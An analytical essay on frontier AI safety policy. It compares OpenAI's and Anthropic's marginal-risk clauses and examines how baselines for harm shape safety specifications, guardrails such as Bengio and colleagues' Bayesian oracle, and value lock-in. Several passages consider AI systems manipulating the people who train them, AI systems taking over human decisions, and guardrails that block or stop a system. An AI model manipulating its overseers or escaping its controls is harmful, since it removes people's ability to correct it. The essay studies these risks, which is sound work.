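|---|---|---|---|
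| OpenAI | "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons | How much the model helps a novice who has all the tools available in 2021 | No |
| OpenAI | "High" threshold for AI self-improvement | Researchers' own baseline in 2024 | No |
| OpenAI | Judging whether safeguards are sufficient | Takes account of the risk from other companies' models | Yes |
| OpenAI | Marginal risk | Allows weaker safeguards after a rival's release | Yes |
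| Anthropic | Threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | What a well-funded team could do with, for example, the best models of 2023 | No |
| Anthropic | Assessment of each threat | The risk that remains after safeguards, in absolute terms | No |
| Anthropic | Marginal risk analysis | The risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose | Yes |
| Anthropic | Commitment to delay when in the lead | Whether a competitor will soon have a comparable model | Yes |

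OpenAI's marginal risk clause applies if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities, the two danger levels in OpenAI's framework, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area if three conditions hold: the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI acknowledges the change publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's.

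Anthropic's earlier policy did not centre on such a comparison. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". The 2026 version explains that this commitment applied regardless of what other developers did, and that Anthropic no longer makes it on that basis. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own.

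Anthropic may rely partly on marginal risk even when it judges the absolute risk from the industry's models to be high. If it does, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects from going ahead, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it, along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

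A lead over competitors can also make Anthropic's duties stricter. If it has, or will soon have, a model that could automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it commits to delaying development and deployment as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

### A baseline that rises with each release

The main objection to marginal risk is that every release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose an amateur who tries to make a biological weapon with the tools of 2021 has a 1 per cent chance of success. A company may release a model only if it raises this chance by no more than one percentage point above the best model already available. After ten releases that each add the full point, the chance is 11 per cent. Every company can truthfully say that its model added very little. Against a fixed 2021 baseline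 with the same allowance, only the first release would have passed.

The comparison also resembles Alice's defence that Eve would have robbed Bob anyway. Two companies could each excuse a dangerous model by pointing to the other's. Neither company could have avoided the risks from other systems on its own, but the two could have avoided them together. OpenAI's clause is narrower than Alice's defence because it applies only if the rival has released its model, whereas Eve had only planned her robbery.

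OpenAI's other conditions limit the decline but don't rule it out. Two companies with the same clause could not keep undercutting each other, since each would have to stay more protective than the other. But a third company with no such policy could weaken its safeguards repeatedly, and both could weaken theirs in response while staying slightly more protective. The condition about overall risk doesn't prevent this, because each increase in risk may be too small to count as meaningful. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI introduced it.

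Marginal risk has the advantage of measuring what a decision would change. If a freely available model already gives full instructions for a weapon, withholding a second model that gives the same ones prevents few attacks, and putting strict safeguards on the second model may stop legitimate researchers from using it.

Anthropic also argues that if one developer pauses to improve safety while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. It acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Under a marginal risk rule, the developers with the weakest protections also set the standard, because their models raise the baseline. The argument therefore supports binding rules on every developer, which Anthropic also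 recommends, more strongly than it supports trusting each company's own comparison.

People disagree about how much Anthropic's new policy changed. Karnofsky (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the company had always warned in earlier versions that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A commenter on the forum LessWrong replies that moving from an unconditional policy to a conditional one is a massive change. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, concludes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

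A date in a company's policy fixes the baseline only while the company keeps that date. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) records that the fourth revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Such revisions can correct a poorly set threshold or relax a strict one. To tell which, outsiders need a measure that stays the same when the policy changes. Anthropic provides for one by promising to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. An absolute figure would show a rise from 1 to 11 per cent, where ten separate marginal assessments would each show a rise of only one percentage point.

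## Whether forbidding harm fixes fewer values than prescribing good

A company has to define a catastrophe to give an absolute figure for catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to describe a good future. Dalrymple's research plan in *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023) builds on that difference. He proposes that engineers specify the absence of a catastrophe instead of trying to specify "value". They might also specify a handful of limited tasks, such as supplying clean water. This would give humanity time to work out how to align AI with its values, which he considers harder than reducing the risk of extinction.

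The same reasoning suggests an argument about value lock-in, with two premises and a conclusion:

1. A harm prohibition excludes some futures and doesn't rank the rest, while a positive value specification ranks futures or sets a goal.
2. People agree more about harms than about goods.
3. Fixing a harm prohibition therefore locks in less than fixing a positive value specification.

Dalrymple's plan relies mainly on the first premise. Two twentieth-century philosophers, Karl Popper and Bernard Gert, offer better support for the second.

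### Popper and Gert on harms and goods

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper argued that reducing suffering should come before promoting happiness. He wrote that a person in pain makes a direct moral appeal for help, but that there is no similar appeal to make someone who is doing well happier. In his essay "Utopia and Violence" he added the political argument that people can agree fairly easily on the worst evils of their society, such as poverty and disease, because they can see them, whereas an ideal society exists only in people's plans. He thought argument alone could not settle a dispute between rival ideals, so planners who pursue one are likely to end up using force against people who prefer another.

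A government that follows Popper's advice to reduce suffering ranks futures by how much suffering they contain, so the advice isn't a harm prohibition. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that if nothing else limits such a ranking, a ruler with a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly would have a duty to use it, since the dead don't suffer. A harm prohibition forbids this as long as U measures how well a life goes. If U measured only suffering, the prohibition would allow the killing, because it would leave everyone at the best possible level.

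Gert's account of morality is closer to a prohibition on harm. He listed five harms that every rational person wants to avoid unless they have an adequate reason not to: death, pain, disability, loss of freedom and loss of pleasure. Each corresponds to a moral rule, such as "do not kill", and he added five more rules, including ones against deceiving and cheating. Gert pointed out that a person can obey rules like "do not kill" towards everybody all the time, but nobody can help everybody all the time. He didn't expect rational people to agree on a single best way to live.

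Two of the harms on Gert's list are losses, so they need a baseline. Suppose Ben has let Ana swim in his pond for years and then fences it off. She has lost a pleasure if the baseline is what she had, but not if it is what she was entitled to. Gert also accepted that people who share his list can disagree about which harms are worse and whom the rules protect. His list is good evidence that people agree on which kinds of things are harms, but a prohibition also has to specify how much of each is too much, what baseline to measure it against, and whom it protects.

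### How few futures a prohibition can leave

The first premise is true by definition, but it doesn't determine how many futures remain. In the water example, a baseline with no slack leaves only one future, so the lack of a ranking makes no difference, and a baseline with negative slack leaves none.

The difference between forbidding and prescribing can also be a matter of wording. "Leave nobody with less than 3 units" is a prohibition, and "see that everybody has at least 3 units" is a prescription, but a system that hands out all the water has to do the same thing to obey either. The two rules require different actions only when somebody can fall short without the system's involvement. If a neighbour whom the system doesn't supply runs out of water, only the prescription requires the system to help. Such cases will become rarer as an AI system controls more of the world.

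With a no-action baseline, doing nothing is always permitted, because it leaves everyone at the baseline. But if the rule forbids even slightly raising anyone's risk of ending up below the baseline, it may permit very little else. The system couldn't send an ambulance to a patient, because the ambulance might hit a cyclist on the way. If the patient then died, the rule wouldn't count her death as harm, because she would also have died if the system had done nothing. Almost every action that affects many people carries some risk of this kind, so the system could do little more under this rule than if it were switched off.

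Dalrymple's plan allows some risk, because a system that tried to minimise the chance of catastrophe could always reduce it a little further by gaining more power. He would cap the system's score at a reasonable probability of success, such as 98 per cent, so that it has no incentive to exceed that level. He would also penalise a plan for diverging from the path the world would take if no powerful AI system acted.

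That penalty uses a no-action baseline for the whole world, and it applies to improvements as well as harms. Suppose two plans both avoid catastrophe and supply the same clean water, but one also leads to a new hospital. The plan without the hospital may score better because it changes less. The definition of catastrophe doesn't rank the permitted futures, but the penalty ranks them by how closely they resemble a world without powerful AI. Dalrymple includes the penalty to stop the system from seizing control of things unrelated to its task, but it makes his full proposal do more than the first premise describes.

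The penalty could also backfire, since a system might reduce divergence by forcing people to behave as predicted. Dalrymple proposes keeping the system's model highly uncertain about what people will do, so that leaving them alone is the best way to limit the largest possible divergence. A commenter on the post asked how he would define divergence, since anything useful the system does will have side effects that spread far into the future. Providing clean water, for instance, changes which children survive.

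### What people agree about when they agree about harm

Suppose an AI system manages the grain store in a village where a third of the people have always gone hungry, and it leaves them hungry. Nearly everyone can agree that their hunger is an evil, so Popper's point applies. But the system hasn't harmed them on a status quo baseline, since they were hungry before, or on a no-action baseline if they would have been just as hungry without it. It has harmed them only if the baseline is a minimum amount of food or an entitlement to it.

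Popper had in mind agreement about which conditions are bad to be in. That agreement is a good reason to use a minimum as the baseline, at least near the bottom of the scale. It doesn't support a prohibition with a status quo or counterfactual baseline, because under those baselines a person can be in a terrible condition without having been harmed. People who say that harm is easier to agree on than good may therefore be defending a minimum baseline when the system they are discussing uses a different one.

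The people planning such systems have not assumed agreement either. In a call for research on safety specifications, ARIA asked for methods to help groups deliberate about acceptable risk and bargain over "irreconcilable differences" in people's goals, risk tolerances and preferences. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help by generating cases in which two candidate specifications disagree. If one engineer proposed minimum need for the farmers and another proposed equal entitlement, such a tool would show them (3,5) and (5,3), which only minimum need would permit. The engineers would still have to resolve the disagreement.

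Every harm on Gert's list has a corresponding good. Someone who agrees that losing freedom is bad will usually agree that having it is good, so people may agree about basic goods almost as much as about basic harms. They start to disagree when they have to weigh one good against another, for example when more safety means less freedom. A prohibition can avoid some of this weighing if it sets a separate minimum for each good. If it uses a single baseline for overall well-being, somebody has to decide how much health makes up for a given loss of freedom, just as they would when prescribing good.

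Dalrymple now puts more weight on agreement about goods. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), he argues that global coordination on the safe use of AI is no longer plausible, so the crucial question is whether aligned AI systems can recognise "shared notions of good" and form defensive coalitions. He still sees verified software as essential. His reason for the change is political, so it doesn't show that people agree more about goods than about harms. But it suggests that a plan to specify only catastrophe may be hard to sustain when nobody can get all developers to adopt it.

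### Outcomes below every plausible baseline

A defender of prohibitions can answer these objections by forbidding much less. If an AI system killed most of humanity, its victims would be worse off than before, worse off than if it had done nothing, below any minimum, and deprived of what they were owed. A rule against mass death therefore seems to require no choice of baseline. Some rules can be narrower still. One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. An engineer can write that specification without mentioning anyone's well-being.

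If extinction is the main danger, this reply covers the most important case. But a rule that forbade only outcomes below every plausible baseline would permit all other outcomes for as long as it was in force. The table applies this rule to four futures.

| Future | Status quo | No action | Minimum standard | Entitlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system kills most people | Harm | Harm | Harm | Harm |
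| The poorest third of the world stays poor | No harm | No harm | Harm | Depends on what others owe them |
| AI systems take over people's major decisions, and people become healthier and richer | Depends on how much freedom counts towards well-being | Depends on the same thing | No harm, unless freedom has its own minimum | Harm, if people have a right to govern themselves |
| An AI system blocks medical research, and treatments stay as they are | No harm | Harm to people whom new treatments would have helped | No harm to those already above it | Depends on whether anyone has a right to progress |

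Only mass death counts as harm in every column. A rule against mass death alone would permit permanent poverty, lost autonomy and lost progress. A designer could add rules against these, but each addition requires choosing a baseline, which the narrow rule was meant to avoid. Dalrymple and colleagues arrange safety specifications on a scale, and the one at the top encodes everything humans might want in every context. A prohibition moves towards that end of the scale as it expands to cover more harms.

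Defining some catastrophes may require specifying many human values. Commenters on Dalrymple's post discuss one in which AI-powered propaganda makes everyone effectively insane. One of them considers this "values-complete", meaning that nobody could specify it without first specifying human values, because a checker would have to tell whether an argument was leading people towards something wrong. Dalrymple replies that under his plan the superintelligent system would argue only that a proposal meets the specification. People would settle the moral questions while drafting the specification, with help from AI systems no smarter than humans. That may well keep the system from manipulating them, but the drafters would still have to make the choices about values.

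Even causing mass death can fail to count as harm on the no-action baseline if a rival's AI system was about to kill the same people, just as Alice's robbery didn't count because of Eve. A rule that forbids only what all four baselines count as harm would then permit the killing. Defenders could reply that a no-action baseline that gives this result isn't plausible, and most people would agree. But they would be rejecting the baseline because of its result, so they would be judging which killings are wrong before choosing a baseline.

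The rule also depends on a judgment about whose lives count, one of the questions on which Gert expected disagreement. Farmers kill tens of billions of animals a year. If animals count, present farming causes mass death, and a rule that used the status quo as its model of safety would protect it. A rule that excludes animals also builds in a value judgment.

People who never exist are even harder to cover with a rule against harm. Suppose people have fewer and fewer children because they prefer the company of AI systems, and humanity dies out after three centuries. Everyone lives a long and pleasant life, and nobody falls below any of the four baselines. A rule could forbid extinction itself, but it would then not only protect particular people from harm but also promote a goal, the continued existence of humanity.

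### Combining the four baselines

Each division in the water example counts as harm on at least one of the four baselines. A system could therefore forbid divisions that count as harm on too many baselines.

| The system forbids a division if it counts as harm on | Permitted divisions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| at least one baseline | none | 0 |
| at least two baselines | (4,4) | 1 |
| at least three baselines | (4,4), (5,3), (6,2) | 3 |
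| all four baselines | (3,5), (4,4), (5,3), (6,2), (7,1) | 5 |

Under the strictest rule, nobody could accuse the system of ignoring their idea of harm, but the rule can't be satisfied. It means giving each farmer the highest amount that any of the four baselines gives them. Ana would get the 6 units she had last year, and Ben would get the 4 units of an equal share. That requires 10 units, and there are only 8.

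The most lenient rule excludes only (0,8), (1,7), (2,6) and (8,0). It guarantees each farmer only the lowest level on the list, which is 3 for Ana, from minimum need, and 1 for Ben, from what he could pump himself. This is the nearest the example has to a rule against outcomes below every plausible baseline, and it leaves five futures open. But because it omits any protection that even one baseline doesn't support, it allows (7,1), where Ben has a third of the water he needs to get by, and (3,5), where Ana has half of what she had last year.

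Adding a baseline can also shrink its protection. Suppose Ben claims the whole spring belongs to him, so he is entitled to 8 units and Ana to none. If this counts as a fifth plausible baseline, (0,8) no longer counts as harm on all of them, and the system may leave Ana with no water. Someone therefore has to keep such claims off the list, and deciding which baselines are plausible is a value judgment.

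The intermediate rules treat baselines as votes, so the result depends on how people count them. Suppose an engineer adds the average of the past five years, which is also (6,2). A majority is now three of the five baselines. The system forbids (5,3) because it is harmful under three of them: the average, last year's shares and equal entitlement. It permits (4,4) and (6,2) because each is harmful under only two. The new baseline adds no new idea of what the farmers deserve, yet adding it rules out the compromise between the two divisions that remain.

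In the post, Dalrymple suggests combining people's views by bargaining. Everyone would submit their own models and specifications, and the system would look for a Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would get without a deal. That no-deal outcome is also a baseline, and Dalrymple proposes using a "random dictator", a lottery whose winner decides what happens.

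A commenter objects that this would give enormous influence to a few fanatics who want an AI system to torture heretics. Suppose the lottery picks a dictator from a thousand people. If chosen, 999 of them would leave a certain heretic at a well-being of 50, and the last would have her tortured, which would put her at −1,000,000. Her average well-being under the lottery is about −950, so almost any deal counts as a gain for her, even one in which she suffers badly. The fanatic's willingness to torture her lowers her baseline, much as Eve's plan to rob Bob lowered Bob's.

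### A bound on the probability of harm

Engineers could leave the definition of harm open and try to guarantee that harm is unlikely, whatever harm turns out to be. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove a result of this kind in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They assume that one of many theories about the world is true, but nobody knows which. Each theory gives a probability that an action will cause harm. A guardrail, a program that checks each action before the system takes it, needs an upper limit on the probability given by the true theory.

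Suppose there are four theories, with these invented figures:

| Theory | Probability given the evidence so far | Chance of harm it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% |
| B | 30% | 4% |
| C | 8% | 30% |
| D | 2% | 90% |

The guardrail works as follows:

1. It lists the theories from most to least probable.
2. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those above it.
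3. It takes the highest chance of harm that any remaining theory predicts.
4. It blocks the action if that chance is above a set limit.

With α at 0.1, the guardrail keeps theories A and B. Theory C has 8 per cent and would need 9.8 to be kept. The highest prediction from the remaining theories is 4 per cent, so the action passes if the limit is 5 per cent. With α at 0.01, all four theories remain, the highest prediction is 90 per cent, and the guardrail blocks the action.

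A smaller α makes the guarantee stronger. The probability that the true chance of harm never exceeds the guardrail's estimate is at least 1 − α/p, where p is the probability the true theory had before any evidence came in. If each theory started at 25 per cent, this lower bound is 60 per cent for α = 0.1 and 96 per cent for α = 0.01. The result requires the true theory to be on the list with a probability above zero, but the evidence doesn't have to come from a stable source.

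Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simple game. An agent chooses among the ten arms of a slot machine up to 25 times, and the machine explodes if a payout is too high, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. Over 10,000 games with α close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and the agent often died. With α close to 0, it rejected almost every action, so the agent seldom died but earned little. The limit in the fourth step also matters because risk accumulates over turns. If every action carried a 10 per cent risk of death, the agent would have about a 93 per cent chance of dying within 25 turns.

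The theorem treats harm as something that either happens or doesn't. Bengio and colleagues describe their approach as "agnostic" about definitions and mention those of Richens and colleagues and of Beckers and colleagues as possibilities. This makes the theorem widely applicable, but it works equally well for any baseline. If the system is certain to give each farmer 4 units, the probability of harm is 100 per cent when the baseline is last year's shares and zero when it is minimum need. Both figures are correct, and the guardrail blocks the action under the first baseline and permits it under the second.

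Bengio and colleagues assume that any ambiguity in the definition becomes part of the uncertainty about which theory is true. This is sensible for many ambiguities, because evidence can show what people meant, but it works less well for baselines. Suppose two theories make identical predictions about how much water each farmer will get, but one counts a share below last year's as harm and the other counts a share below minimum need. Measuring the water won't change the relative probabilities the designer first gave them. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about two theories, one defining "harm" as actual harm and the other as recorded harm, which evidence can't tell apart as long as the records are accurate. The system could learn from people's judgments of harm, but it would then learn those people's baseline.

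A contextualist such as Norcross would object to the assumption that one of the listed theories contains the true definition of harm. If no single comparison is correct, none of them does, and the theorem does not apply until someone chooses a baseline.

### When the guardrail blocks everything

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes handling imperfect safety specifications with a guardrail that would stop an AI agent from acting if, under any plausible interpretation of the specification, the probability of a violation exceeds some threshold. This protects people from an engineer who commits to one interpretation too early. But if the interpretations are the four baselines in the water example, the guardrail becomes the rule that forbids any division that is harmful under at least one baseline, and it blocks all nine divisions.

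If the system hands out nothing, the farmers still get the no-action shares, (4,1). Ana then gets 2 units less than last year. Ben gets 1 unit less than last year, 2 less than his minimum need and 3 less than an equal share. If the system had handed out (4,4), the only shortfall would have been Ana's 2 units against the status quo baseline. The cautious guardrail therefore prevents an outcome that is harmful on one baseline and allows one that is harmful on three.

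This happens because a guardrail checks the actions an agent proposes but not what happens when it blocks them. In the slot machine experiment, the game ended if the guardrail rejected every action. Stopping may be harmless for a system that writes advertisements, but stopping one that already runs a water supply or a hospital harms people. A design that always treats stopping as safe uses a no-action baseline, even if its specification lists several others.

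### Whether anyone can specify harm completely

In *What is Harm?*, Young (2025) argues that no specification could capture harm completely. If that were true, every fixed prohibition would leave out some harms and make its mistakes permanent.

Young's argument uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy of harm measures how uncertain we are whether an outcome is harmful before we consult the specification. The mutual information measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem states that the mutual information is always less than the entropy when harm is "external" to the specification, meaning that something else determines what is harmful. The proof sketch is that external harm contains information the specification lacks, and a perfect specification would have to contain all of it.

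The first step assumes what the theorem is supposed to prove. A specification can be separate from what it describes and still match it exactly. For example, whether each farmer gets at least 3 units is a fact about water, external to any document, but an engineer can list the six divisions that leave someone with less, and that list removes all uncertainty about who falls below minimum need. Real harm is surely far more complicated than a count of water units, as Young could reply, but then the difficulty comes from that complexity, which the theorem doesn't measure.

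Young proposes to estimate the entropy from how much people disagree when they label cases. In one of the paper's examples, labels for a thousand medical cases have an entropy of 0.8 bits and the system captures 0.4, so half of the information is missing. But if some people use one baseline and the rest use another, no specification could match them all, and the missing half isn't a fact about harm that the engineers overlooked. In the water example, the score depends on whose judgment counts as the truth. The list of six forbidden divisions captures all the information about harm on the minimum-need baseline, but only about 39 per cent on the equal-entitlement baseline if all nine divisions are equally likely.

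Young also conjectures that an ambiguous concept such as harm prevents a system from guaranteeing its own alignment or fully trusting its own criteria. These conjectures support the modest advice that systems should recognise when a case is unclear, and that advice doesn't depend on the theorem.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a different limit. For sufficiently expressive systems, no procedure can decide in every case, while the system is running, whether an action will cause harm. Such proofs usually involve a program that runs a second program and causes harm as soon as the second one finishes. A procedure that could always predict the harm could also always tell whether the second program would finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do that.

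The proof works for any definition of harm, so it doesn't favour one baseline over another. It also works if the program does something good, rather than harmful, when the other program finishes, so prescribing good has the same problem as forbidding harm. The proof applies only to procedures that must handle every possible case, so engineers can still verify many restricted systems, such as a simple irrigation controller.

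A more practical difficulty, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes, is that a foolproof specification might have to spell out an exponentially large number of unacceptable behaviours. If an action's acceptability depends on 30 yes-or-no features of the situation, there are more than a billion combinations. A baseline avoids the list by reducing each outcome to one number and comparing it with another. This explains much of the appeal of formal definitions of harm, but engineers still have to make all the judgments they would have listed when they choose U and B.

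### How much a rule excludes and how easily people can change it

A rule can exclude more futures yet commit the farmers to less over time if it is temporary. Suppose they adopt equal entitlement, which permits only one division, for one year and then choose again. If they instead adopted the lenient rule irrevocably, they would have five permitted divisions, but the system would have to reserve 3 units for Ana even if she retired from farming and needed only 1.

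Value lock-in therefore depends on how much a rule excludes and how easily people can revise it, but the argument's two premises concern only the rule's content. An irrevocable prohibition can lock in more than a positive value specification that people review every year. Popper considered both factors. He wanted governments to deal with urgent evils through small reforms, partly because people can notice and correct the mistakes in them.

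In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2025) argues that the danger lies in "closure", the point at which a specification stops updating from the process it governs. He distinguishes four kinds of closure: the system's parameters stop changing, its objective becomes fixed, human oversight ends or becomes a formality, or the concepts the system uses to interpret values freeze. He counts a system as closed if both its objective and its concepts are fixed, even if it keeps learning in other ways.

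Frozen concepts are a particular risk for a harm prohibition. In one of Spizzirri's examples, engineers train an assistant to get users' consent, which at the time means explicit approval. The assistant later builds such a close relationship with its users that they approve things they would otherwise refuse. Under the old concept, this approval counts the same as free consent. A prohibition that treated approval as proof of no harm would still permit these things, and changing the number B wouldn't help, because the mistake is in what U measures.

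Spizzirri's remedy is a specification that changes continuously through the system's dealings with people. He thinks a fixed specification replaced every hour would be less out of date but still the same kind of specification. This remedy creates serious problems for a harm prohibition. A proof applies to a particular specification, so a verifier has to know which one is in force. A system that helps reshape its own standard could also influence the people it learns from, a danger Spizzirri recognises when he requires an open specification to resist manipulation. He leaves open whether anyone can build such a system, and he considers closed specifications often adequate for limited tools that people monitor from outside.

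Dalrymple relies instead on time-limited deployments, enforced by a shutdown timer. Each specification stays fixed, and so verifiable, until people get a chance to change it. He adds that the definition of catastrophe must be good enough to keep most humans physically and mentally intact. Otherwise there might be nobody able to change the specification. For the same reason, a prohibition may need to exclude futures in which AI systems take over all major decisions, even if people are healthy and rich. Such a rule would exclude more futures than a rule against mass death alone, but it could lock in fewer values, because people would still be able to revise it.

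Lawyers and economists have long dealt with contracts that don't cover every situation. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare an AI system's objective to such an incomplete contract. Parties sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose because they expect to renegotiate when they know more, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that AI designers could similarly put off some decisions about rewards.

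Renegotiation also has a baseline, which is what happens if the parties can't agree. Suppose last year's shares, (6,2), continue automatically unless both farmers accept a change. Ana can then veto any change, so the rule is effectively permanent even though it is formally open to revision. If the rule expires instead, and the system stops handing out water until they agree on a new one, the farmers fall back to (4,1). Any division from (4,4) to (7,1) would then leave both farmers at least as well off as no deal, so an equal split becomes possible. Ana can still hold out for most of the 3 spare units, because she can get by without an agreement and Ben can't.
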